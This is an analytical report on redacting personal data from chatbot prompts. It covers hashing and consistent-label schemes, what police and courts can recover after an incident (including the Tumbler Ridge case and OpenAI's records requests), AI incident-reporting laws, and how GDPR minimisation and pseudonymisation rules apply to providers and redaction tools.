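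The provider could tell that a group of strangers was harassing Dana only if everyone shared the same key. A shared key would remove most of the protection, however, because the provider could install the tool, type in her name and read off her token. A separate service could hold the key and limit how many names anyone can look up, but users would then have to trust that service.

### Why an ordinary hash is not enough

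An ordinary hash has no key. It also gives everyone the same token for the same identifier, which makes it a tempting shortcut. The trouble is that anyone can compute it. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10 billion possible values, so at a billion guesses a second, trying them all takes

10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds

Someone can recover a number from its hashed token by hashing every possible number until one matches. The same search works on names, since 10,000 first names and 100,000 surnames give a billion combinations, which take one second to hash. If the hash also uses a secret key of 128 random bits, the searcher would have to guess the key too. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

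Businesses get advice to use unkeyed hashes. Singh and Nagdev call their prompt hashing "privacy-preserving", but their sample code uses MD5, an old hash function, without a key. Nobody could guess a long, original prompt word for word, but someone who knows everything in it except the phone number could find the number with the ten-second search. The sample code also logs the first 80 characters of each prompt, which could give that person much of the other text.

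The hashed safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends to business customers can have the same weakness. If a business hashes e-mail addresses without a secret key, OpenAI could in principle hash the addresses in its own account records and look for matches. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, and a business can prevent it by using a secret key.

### When one person appears under several names

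Even a keyed hash works only if the identifier is written the same way each time. "Dana Whitlock" and "Dana" produce unrelated tokens, and so do a phone number with its country code and the same number without it. Software would have to recognize that two forms refer to the same person or number before it computed the token.

*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) labels related details consistently for AI agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen. One screen might show a full New York address and the next only "5th Ave." PrivacyGuard splits addresses into parts such as street, flat and city, and gives the fragment the same label as the full address if the parts fit together. The cloud model receives only the label. It can request one part, such as the city, which the phone fills in locally.

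Yuan and Li tested PrivacyGuard on 7,800 versions of 240 addresses. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.81 for keeping the same label when an address changed form. A version that reused a label only when the text matched exactly scored 0.04. PrivacyGuard's labels also helped agents finish tasks that required a hidden phone number or address. With two models, the agents completed 17 and 20 of 30 runs, compared with 8 and 7 for exact matching.

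Linking different forms creates a new kind of error. When several labels fit, PrivacyGuard chooses the most recent one. In a test of 6,000 such choices, it was wrong 714 times, or about 12%, and right 5,286 times. A more cautious rule, which creates a new label whenever there is doubt, kept the right label only 4,236 times. A wrong choice could make an agent send a parcel to the wrong address. In a misuse check, it could make innocent questions about two women look like an obsession with one.

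PrivacyGuard leaked between 34% and 83% less than the closest earlier system, but the AI models used to test it could still recover all or part of 12% to 22% of the personal details in five-step sessions. The labels themselves revealed a little, because they show the type of detail and sometimes its length. From these and other clues on the screen, the models worked out the exact value behind about 3% of the labels they tried over five steps.

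PrivacyGuard keeps its labels for only one session, and in the experiments it deleted them after an hour without activity. Yuan and Li make no claim about connecting separate sessions. Their results are encouraging for the matching step, but a provider looking for a stalker would need labels that last for weeks or months.

### The cost of a lasting token

A token that lets the provider link activity also lets it profile people. If the tenant's device always used the same token for Martin Keele, a year of chats might show the provider that this person owns three flats, is going through a divorce and once kept a deposit unfairly. Keele may have no account with the provider and may not know that it holds this information. If the device used a new token in each conversation, the provider would find it harder to connect these facts.

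The file might not stay anonymous either. Suppose the redaction tool has a 2% chance of missing Keele's name in any one prompt, and the misses are independent. Over 50 prompts, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If the missed name appears next to facts the provider has already seen with the token, such as the address of one of the flats, the provider can work out who the token stands for. It can then link all 50 prompts to Martin Keele. With separate placeholders, the same mistake might expose only one conversation.

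Changing the key regularly would limit the harm to privacy. With a new key each month, the provider could connect a few weeks of questions about Dana Whitlock but could not use the tokens to build a file on her over several years. But the provider could also lose track of a stalker who asked one question every few months.

Whether lasting tokens are worth the privacy risk depends on the kind of misuse. In most of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, payment records, network data and wording were enough to link the accounts, so the tokens would have helped little. They would help most when a few people target one private individual. Neither company has published figures on how often it catches such people by matching a victim's name.

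## What can be established after an incident, and who holds the evidence?

Suppose the provider never notices the questions about Dana Whitlock's gym and bus, and one morning her former partner is waiting at her bus stop. She calls the police. They will want to know who wrote the prompts, what he asked, what the chatbot answered, who the target was, whether anyone is in danger now, and whether he has done this before.

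If a user removed personal details with a redaction tool, the provider holds the user's account identifiers and the redacted text. The table matching each placeholder to the original detail, if it still exists, is on the user's laptop.

### What each record can answer

The table is an inference from what each record contains.

| Question | Account identifiers | Redacted text | Mapping table |
|---|---|---|---|
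| Who wrote this? | Usually, if the account details are genuine | Rarely, from style or personal history | Only through the device it is on |
| What was asked and answered? | No | Yes, apart from the missing details | Supplies the missing details |
| Who was the target? | No | Sometimes, from a description | Yes, for any name the tool removed |
| Is anyone in danger now? | Show whom to question | Shows the threat, perhaps without the place or day | Supplies the person, place and date |
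| Did it happen again? | Yes, on the same or linked accounts | Shows similar requests | Shows whether they concern the same person |

The suspect is often easier to trace than the intended victim. How much this matters depends on how the two know each other. If a prompt mentions "my ex, [NAME_1]", police who know whose account it is can probably identify his former partners within hours. But they may have to find the suspect and question him to learn the identity of "the woman who runs past my flat".

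Redaction probably interferes more with warning someone before harm happens than with prosecuting afterwards. Suppose he used the chatbot to write Dana a threatening letter. The provider's copy reads "[NAME_1], I know you moved to [ADDRESS_1]", and the letter she received reads "Dana, I know you moved to 9 Elm Row". The police can fill in both placeholders by comparing the two, so they don't need the mapping table. Before he sends the letter, they have nothing to compare with the provider's copy.

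### Getting records from the provider

Under OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (OpenAI, 2026), police in the US need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant for account data, and a warrant for the content of chats. The request must also identify the account unambiguously and give a time period. Police who suspect Dana's former partner can supply his e-mail address. If she has a stalker she can't identify, her own name doesn't identify the stalker's account, and police would have to ask OpenAI to search everybody's chats for her name.

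Such a search may be impractical even without redaction. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses chats for long-term storage, after which only limited metadata, such as the date, stays searchable. It said that to find every chat mentioning a particular newspaper, it would have to decompress and process billions of them. News publishers suing the company dispute its account of what it could search. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked a judge to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and hidden for two years that it had tools to find their content in ChatGPT's answers. Recent chats may also be easier to search than compressed ones.

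So redaction may prevent a search that the police would rarely get. It hinders the provider's own checks more, since they could have detected Dana's name as the prompt came in.

OpenAI's counts of government requests show what investigators ask for. The late 2025 figures come from its half-yearly report, and the 2026 figures come from its transparency page.

| Type of request | Received, July to December 2025 | Data disclosed | Received, January to June 2026 |
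|---|---|---|---|
| Account data and other non-content records | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content of chats | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received more than four requests for non-content records for every request for content. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025, but the pattern was similar, with 20 for non-content data and two for content. Most of these requests were therefore for data that redaction doesn't affect. This doesn't mean chats are less useful as evidence, since a subpoena is easier to get than a warrant and police often start by asking for the account holder's identity.

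Emergency requests are rarer, but a missing name could do the most harm in them. OpenAI may disclose data without a court order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The police have to describe the emergency and explain how the data would help. If they are trying to find a person in danger, a chat that refers to that person only as [NAME_1] may not help at all.

Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they get a warrant. Without a request, OpenAI may delete a chat within about a month of the user deleting it. A request preserves only what OpenAI has, so a redacted chat will still have placeholders where the personal details were.

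### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police. Over several days, her chats had reportedly described scenarios of gun violence.

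The case followed the stages that providers describe in their own documents. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then decided that she had broken the rules and banned her, but chose not to tell the police. At the time, OpenAI referred a case only if it involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), and the company concluded that hers did not.

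How the company reached that decision is disputed. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company's safety team recommended contacting the police but senior managers overruled it. The victims' families have also sued. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who were already searching electronic devices and social media, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

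Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's changes in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Some predated the shooting. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and the criteria for referral are more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police and regular reviews of its automated systems' thresholds.

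The letter disclosed a second failure, in OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who open new accounts. The system had missed a second account belonging to the attacker, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

### Would redaction have changed the outcome?

Nothing suggests that she used a redaction tool, so we can only infer what effect one would have had. It probably wouldn't have prevented the flag or the ban. A description of a shooting is still violent without the names, and a provider can ban an account without any personal details from the prompts.

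Redaction's effect on the decision about the police is less clear, because that decision depended on whether she was planning a real attack. Of the three things O'Leary's letter lists, redaction would leave the means in the text, since a rifle isn't a personal detail. It could remove the timing by removing a date, and it could remove a target's name or home address. The name of a school would probably have stayed, because Privacy Filter has no category for organisations. A reviewer who read "[DATE_1]" instead of next Tuesday's date might have judged the threat less imminent.

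OpenAI's more flexible criteria reduce this problem, because reviewers no longer need a named target and a date to refer someone to the police. But reviewers will probably also refer more novelists and more teenagers with morbid interests. If those users had redacted their chats, reviewers would have less information that could either clear or incriminate them.

A referral would still have contained the account holder's details, which might have been its most useful part. Police had already responded to several calls about her mental health and had once seized firearms from the household, which they later returned to the owner. If the account was in her real name, police could have connected the chats to that record without needing a name from the prompts.

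O'Leary doesn't explain how OpenAI found the second account, but the timing suggests that staff searched account records for the attacker's name. The failure shows that a provider can hold account identifiers for months without anyone making the connection.

In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

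### Two criminal cases that used chats

The clearest evidence of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's target came from Discord, a chat service run by another company. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington State with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he gave the attacker advice and money and agreed to broadcast the shooting. He has not been convicted. The complaint draws on private Discord messages that he and the attacker exchanged between November 2025 and the day of the attack. In one from January, she asked whether he would report her if she attacked her old high school in town instead of a shopping mall.

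A redaction tool that works only on ChatGPT's website would not have changed these messages. Even if it had processed the one containing "my old high school", it would have found no name to remove, and police who knew who she was could have worked out which school she meant. If she had written only a stranger's name, the tool would have replaced it with a placeholder, and police could not have recovered the name from the placeholder.

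Investigators may also start with a prompt and look for the person who wrote it. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a federal warrant in a Maine case that ordered OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of a child abuse site, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents wanted to know whose account the prompts had come from, although they identified a suspect by other means.

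In this case, the text of a prompt was the clue to the account. Redaction could have made the account harder to find, because a tool might have mistaken Sherlock Holmes for a real person. OpenAI's records would then have contained "[NAME_1]" instead of his name in the sentence it was looking for. OpenAI might still have found the account from the rest of the wording or from the chatbot's reply, but a short prompt may not leave much to match.

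### The mapping table as evidence

For most redacted chats, the mapping table is the only direct record of what the placeholders stood for, and a user can lose it through ordinary use, without intending to hide evidence. Closing *LLM-Redactor* destroys its table, and clearing the browser's data or replacing the laptop would probably destroy Rescriber's.

An investigator also has to check any table that survives. Rescriber lets users edit entries, so a suspect could replace "Dana Whitlock" with the name of a character in a novel he says he is writing. The provider can't contradict him, because it never received the original. The investigator would need other evidence, such as searches for Dana's name in the suspect's browser history. The investigator also has to match each table to the right chat, because the numbering starts again in each conversation. If Monday's table were applied to Tuesday's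 chat, a question about a dentist could appear to be about Dana.

*Prϵϵmpt* encrypts a card number with a key instead of recording it in a table. Anyone who obtains the key and the provider's copy of the prompt can recover the number, even years later. If the user deletes the key, the number is as hard to recover as it would be after deleting a table.

Who could be ordered to hand over the missing details depends on who ran the tool:

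| Who ran the tool | Who can produce the mapping table | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A person on their own device | That person, or police with a warrant for the device | The suspect controls the evidence |
| An employer or other business customer | The organisation | It may not have kept the table |
| A separate redaction service | The service, if it stores tables | It may be in another country |

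The provider isn't in the table because it has no evidence to produce. The maker of a tool that runs entirely on the user's device usually has none either.

Police with a warrant to search a device may still have to get past its password, and US courts disagree about when a suspect can be forced to unlock one. Police would also do better to seize the device before requesting data from OpenAI, which tells users about a government request before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the notice could put someone in danger. Without a secrecy order, that notice could prompt a suspect to delete the one record OpenAI doesn't have.

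People who expect to be in a lawsuit have to preserve relevant records, and a US court can penalise those who destroy them. This duty helps Dana if she brings a claim, but it doesn't restore a table the other side deleted a year earlier. She can also ask the provider for records. OpenAI accepts properly served civil requests and, where it can, tells the user before disclosing anything (OpenAI, 2026).

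An organisation is usually a better source of evidence than a suspect. If the tenant's housing charity redacts prompts centrally, it can keep the table in its backups, and it has no reason to protect a member of staff who misuses the chatbot. Anthropic already asks governments to go directly to the business customer where possible. Under a new arrangement for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer has the text and can choose whether to share it. If the charity were such a customer, it would hold both the redacted chat and the table needed to read it, and an investigator who went only to OpenAI would learn little more than the alert's category and severity.

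### What 20 million chats without names can prove

A copyright case is the largest public test of what can be proved from chats without names. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles and reproducing those articles in ChatGPT's answers. The publishers wanted to search for copies in the chats of users who had no part in the case.

The first dispute was over the 2025 court order that required OpenAI to keep deleted chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the continuing duty, with exceptions. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the duty ended on 26 September, but the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep certain data from the previous months.

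The second dispute was over handing chats to the publishers. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats and eventually agreed to 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI ran software over the sample to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. This process resembles redaction in the browser, except that OpenAI already had the originals.

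OpenAI argued against handing over the whole sample even after this treatment. It told the court that the software wasn't designed to remove private facts that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or a company's source code. It also cited a 2006 case in which AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats. The court rejected this, and a district judge upheld the order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied and gave the publishers access under controls meant to stop them copying or printing irrelevant chats.

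The results appear in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its expert found 24 cases in which ChatGPT had reproduced the publishers' text word for word:

24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00012%

OpenAI reports that the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The lowest rate would be less than one chat in 20 million, so that expert must have used a different total, perhaps the number of individual answers. These figures come from one side's brief. The court had not ruled on the motions by late October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

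Both sides in the lawsuit treated chats without names as usable evidence of what people had asked, what ChatGPT had answered and how often something happened. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so it evidently thinks such records are worth having. Researchers could likewise use redacted chats to estimate how often people ask when [NAME_1] leaves for work.

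The method worked because the publishers were searching for sentences from their own articles, which the software had left in place. Dana Whitlock would be searching for her name, which redaction removes. In the publishers' case, OpenAI could find a missing name in any original chat it had kept. If a browser tool had removed the name before the user sent the prompt, only the user could supply it.

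### Which laws require records or reports?

No law examined here would clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the chats it flagged in June 2025. The main reporting duties concern particular kinds of AI system, child abuse, or disasters much larger than a single stalking case.

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. A general chatbot isn't normally one, though a company could build a high-risk product on a chatbot's model. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain, but for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, they must include the input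 that produced a match.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force that month, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

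The supplier of a high-risk system must also report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. This duty depends on the same definition of high-risk, so it probably starts on the postponed dates too. Under a separate rule, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents since August 2025 and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Of the Act's reporting duties, this one is most likely to bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it covers harm that a model leads to, not every crime by someone who used one.

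US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but not to search for it. OpenAI treats this duty as binding on itself and other leading AI companies. Since 2024 the law has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child, which are more likely to appear in text. A report may include the user's details, the location and the full conversation, but the provider chooses what to include from the information it controls. It must preserve what it reported for a year. If a user asks how to gain the trust of [NAME_1], aged 12, the provider can report the account and the request, but not the child's name.

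California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage) and certain thefts of models and losses of control over them. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured 27, so it would have fallen short of the casualty threshold even if a model had made a serious contribution.

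| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must do | Does it require names from prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Keep logs for at least six months | Not in general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk incidents | Mainly suppliers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers of the most capable models | Document and report serious incidents | No |
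| US child abuse reporting | Online services | Report known material and preserve the report for a year | No, the provider chooses what to include |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |

A provider could therefore meet these duties with redacted prompts, though its reports might be less useful. None of the rules requires a private user to keep a mapping table. But an organisation that runs a high-risk system may have to keep its table for six months if the table forms part of the system's logs.

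The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a duty to warn. A hosting service that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities and provide "all relevant information available". How far this duty covers private chatbot conversations is unsettled. If it does cover them, a provider that noticed the questions about Dana's gym and bus would have to pass on her former partner's account details and the text of his prompts, but it couldn't tell the police whom to warn.

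## What does data minimisation require of providers and of those who redact?

Reporting duties apply to the records a provider already has, while privacy law affects what goes into those records and how long it stays there. The main privacy law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and three principles in its Article 5(1) matter most for redaction.

Under purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes, in the wording of *Data Protection Principles*, a page from Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC. Under storage limitation, the organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

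Minimisation requires a provider to review its data starting from the purpose, as Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)* explains. It sets no absolute limit on how much text the provider may hold. A provider may therefore read prompts to look for misuse if that is a lawful purpose, but it has to justify each kind of detail it keeps. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* says an organisation should settle its purposes when it collects the data, so a provider can't collect names now and find a use for them later.

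The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The tenant has a Leeds phone number, so the UK version would apply to the real letter, but the two laws are still similar enough for the letter to illustrate both.

### Who has to follow the rules?

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data for a controller and follows the controller's instructions. When a consumer uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is the controller. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so the tenant has no duties under it and is free to type Martin Keele's name or leave it out. The exemption doesn't cover OpenAI, and it wouldn't cover a letting agent who pasted the same letter into ChatGPT at work.

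If the tenant uses the housing charity's app, the charity is the controller and the provider is normally its processor. But the charity only wants a letter, while the provider also monitors for abuse to enforce its own rules. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use data counts as a controller for that use. The provider may therefore be a processor when its model writes the letter and a controller when it keeps a copy for 30 days to look for misuse. Regulators look at who actually makes the decisions, so a contract that describes the monitoring as part of the charity's instructions doesn't settle the question.

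The charity's own duties usually favour redaction. The model can write a letter to [NAME_1] and the app can put the name back, so the charity would struggle to explain why the provider needed the name. Article 32, on security, also lists pseudonymisation as a suitable measure. An organisation has less control when staff use a chatbot without permission. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that this can amount to a data breach, citing an employee at a doctor's practice who had entered patients' medical details.

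Redaction isn't always the better choice for an organisation. In the study by Ralevski and colleagues, GPT-4 missed twice as many housing problems after software removed or altered details in the medical notes. A hospital using such a system to find patients in need would have a good argument that it needs the dates and places. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which could be a problem for tools that insert realistic but false details.

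### Is monitoring a lawful purpose?

Consumers rarely give separate consent to abuse monitoring, so the most likely legal basis for it is Article 6(1)(f). To rely on this, the provider must name a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's, show that the personal data are necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned, which must not override it.

Providers can easily name a legitimate interest for most monitoring. The GDPR's introductory text recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gave another example, developing a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour.

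Helping the police is harder to justify. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a private company can't normally claim a legitimate interest in sharing information to help the authorities fight crime, because this is unrelated to its business. It could share the information if the law required it to. The GDPR's introductory text also accepts that a company has a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime in an individual case. OpenAI therefore has a strong case for looking for stalking as a misuse of its product, and for reporting a stalker it finds. It would have a weaker case for keeping everyone's chats in case the police wanted them later.

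No regulator appears to have decided whether a chatbot provider's abuse monitoring keeps too much data. The EDPB's 2024 report on ChatGPT dealt mainly with training data, accuracy and what OpenAI tells people. In its opinion on AI models, the Board suggested replacing names and e-mail addresses in training data with fake ones. This is a form of redaction, but a model can learn to write letters without real names in its training data, whereas checking for misuse may sometimes require knowing whom a prompt is about.

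### Does the provider need the text, and does it need the names?

In the Meta case, the Court asked whether the company could achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means. A provider could answer that question differently for the text of a prompt than for the names in it.

A classifier has to process a request to assess it, so the provider can easily justify scanning the text. Storing the text for weeks is harder to justify. Anthropic and Google log everything for some of the most capable models, but Google logs much less for most of its own cloud models. How much storage is necessary may therefore depend on what a model can do.

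A provider can hardly avoid processing names during the scan, because it has to process them even to remove them. Its main choice is what to store afterwards. Placeholders hardly affected recall in Wang and colleagues' experiment with phone scams, so a provider would find it hard to argue that it needs names to detect fraud. It has a better argument for keeping names to detect stalking, because the victim's name may be the only link between questions from two accounts.

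It isn't clear how much loss of effectiveness the Court's test allows. On a strict reading, even a small drop would justify keeping the names, because a check that finds 92 scams out of 100 is less effective than one that finds 94. But the provider would first have to show that there is a drop. The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, explains in its guidance on minimisation that organisations must be able to demonstrate that they collect and hold only the data they need. Nobody has published a direct test of whether removing names makes checks less effective, and that lack of evidence should count against a provider that claims to need the names.

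Even if the names are necessary, the provider has to consider the people named, and what they could reasonably expect is an important factor. The tenant has an account and can read OpenAI's privacy policy, but Martin Keele has no reason to expect that a chatbot company holds a complaint about him. The daughter's interests weigh more heavily because Article 6(1)(f) emphasises the protection of children.

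Dana Whitlock would presumably not want a technology company to store her name next to the location of her gym, but she would want it to notice that her former partner keeps asking about her. Her safety counts in favour of keeping the name, since Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties as well as the provider's own. However, a provider can't tell in advance whether a name belongs to someone like Keele or someone like Dana.

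The table applies the whole test to both kinds of data. Its conclusions are inferred from the legal rules and the evidence on detection, not taken from a decided case.

| Step | Prompt text | Names and numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and stopping misuse | The same |
| Legitimate interest | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary for the automated scan? | Yes | Hard to avoid unless the user redacts |
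| Necessary in stored chats without a flag? | If the provider compares requests over time | Doubtful for fraud, more plausible for stalking |
| Necessary in flagged chats? | Yes, for review and appeals | Often, especially if someone may be in danger |
| Do people's interests override it? | Probably not, if storage is short and few staff have access | Depends on whose name it is and what the prompt is about |

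The provider also has to repeat the test for each purpose. Keeping Dana's name to investigate a threat doesn't permit it to train a model on the name. People can object to any use based on legitimate interests, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A stalker's objection would probably fail, while Keele's might succeed. However, Keele is unlikely to learn that the provider is using his details.

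### Health, crime and people who never agreed

Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. To process such data, the provider needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A legitimate interest is not enough. Abuse monitoring doesn't clearly fit any of the exceptions. The tenant could perhaps give consent for the daughter's asthma, but typing it into a chatbot may not count as explicit consent to monitoring. A user can't consent for a friend whose depression they mention.

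The Meta judgment makes this harder for providers. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set unless an exception covers it. Read literally, that could include almost any large store of chats. The Court was more lenient with search engines in 2019, when it expected them to deal with sensitive data mainly after someone asked them to remove a link. It is unclear whether the Court would treat chatbots the same way.

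Redaction helps with this problem only if it removes either the sensitive fact or the link to a person. The tenant's redacted prompt still mentions the asthma, and the account shows whose daughter has it. Replacing a friend's name helps more, because "[NAME_1] is depressed" doesn't reveal an identifiable person's health unless the rest of the chat shows who [NAME_1] is.

Article 10 covers data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may use such data only under official control or if EU or national law authorises it. A prompt that mentions a neighbour's conviction for assault clearly contains such data. A note on the user's account that reads "suspected stalking" might also count, since it records a possible offence by an identifiable person. If it does, whether the provider may keep it depends partly on national law, so the answer might differ between countries.

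The GDPR also gives rights to people mentioned in other people's prompts. When a controller obtains someone's data from another person, Article 14 normally requires it to inform the person the data is about within a month. OpenAI can't realistically write to every landlord, colleague and former partner that its users mention. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and providers presumably rely on it. They would need the exception less often if more users redacted their prompts.

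### What Articles 25 and 11 add

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, for example through pseudonymisation. By default, a system should process only the data each purpose requires. What this duty demands depends on cost and on what current technology can do. As better redaction software becomes available, it gets harder for a provider to argue that removing names from its stored chats would be too difficult. That argument would be especially awkward for OpenAI, which gives away a redaction model that runs on a laptop. OpenAI could still argue that the model isn't reliable enough, because it misses many phone numbers in short messages, or that the company needs the names.

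Article 25 applies to controllers, not directly to companies that only make software. If a browser extension never sends prompts to its maker, the maker probably isn't a controller for those prompts. An employer that installs the extension is a controller and has to check that it works well enough for the data its staff handle.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller whose purpose doesn't require it to identify someone needn't obtain or keep extra information just to comply with the regulation. Suppose Martin Keele asks OpenAI for everything it holds about him. OpenAI's copy of the letter has [NAME_1] in place of his name, and OpenAI doesn't have to ask the tenant for the mapping table. It may have to reply if Keele supplies information that lets it find the letter, but his name and address won't help if the tool removed both.

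A provider therefore can't argue that users must send real names so that the people they mention can exercise their privacy rights. Article 11 doesn't prevent a provider from keeping names for another purpose, such as monitoring, but the provider would have to show that the names are necessary for that purpose.

### When is redacted text still personal data?

If a text isn't personal data for the provider, the GDPR doesn't limit how long the provider keeps it or what it does with it. The most important ruling on this is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice issued on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm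 Deloitte, which didn't have the list that connected the codes to people.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that the SRB should have told the authors about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU set the lower court's judgment aside, according to the Court's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) lists three main findings: personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for whoever receives it, and the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects their data. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation in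 the same words as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

The tenant's redacted letter resembles the comments sent to Deloitte, except that Deloitte didn't know who had written the comments, while OpenAI has the tenant's account. The letter is therefore still personal data about the tenant, however thoroughly the tool removed names.

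Whether the redacted text is personal data about Martin Keele depends on whether OpenAI has a reasonable way to identify him. The mapping table is on the tenant's device, and OpenAI has no ordinary way to get it. But if the tenant's billing address is the flat with the mould, OpenAI could find the owner by buying the Land Registry's record of the property for a few pounds. The law considers the cost, the time needed and the available technology, so a cheap five-minute search counts for much more than a month of detective work. The AI agents that identified scientists from their interviews make such searches cheaper, so they could bring more redacted text within the definition of personal data.

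The charity's app is closer to the Deloitte case. If the app removes the names and sends no user identifier, the provider may be unable to identify either the tenant or Keele. The text might then not be personal data for the provider, at least when the provider acts for its own purposes. It remains personal data for the charity, which has the mapping table. The charity must still tell its clients that it passes their information to an AI company, because the Court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's position, not Deloitte's.

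The same reasoning applies to the lasting tokens that would let a provider recognise a person across conversations:

| What the provider receives | Is it personal data for the provider? |
|---|---|
| Redacted text from a logged-in account | Yes, about the user, and perhaps about others |
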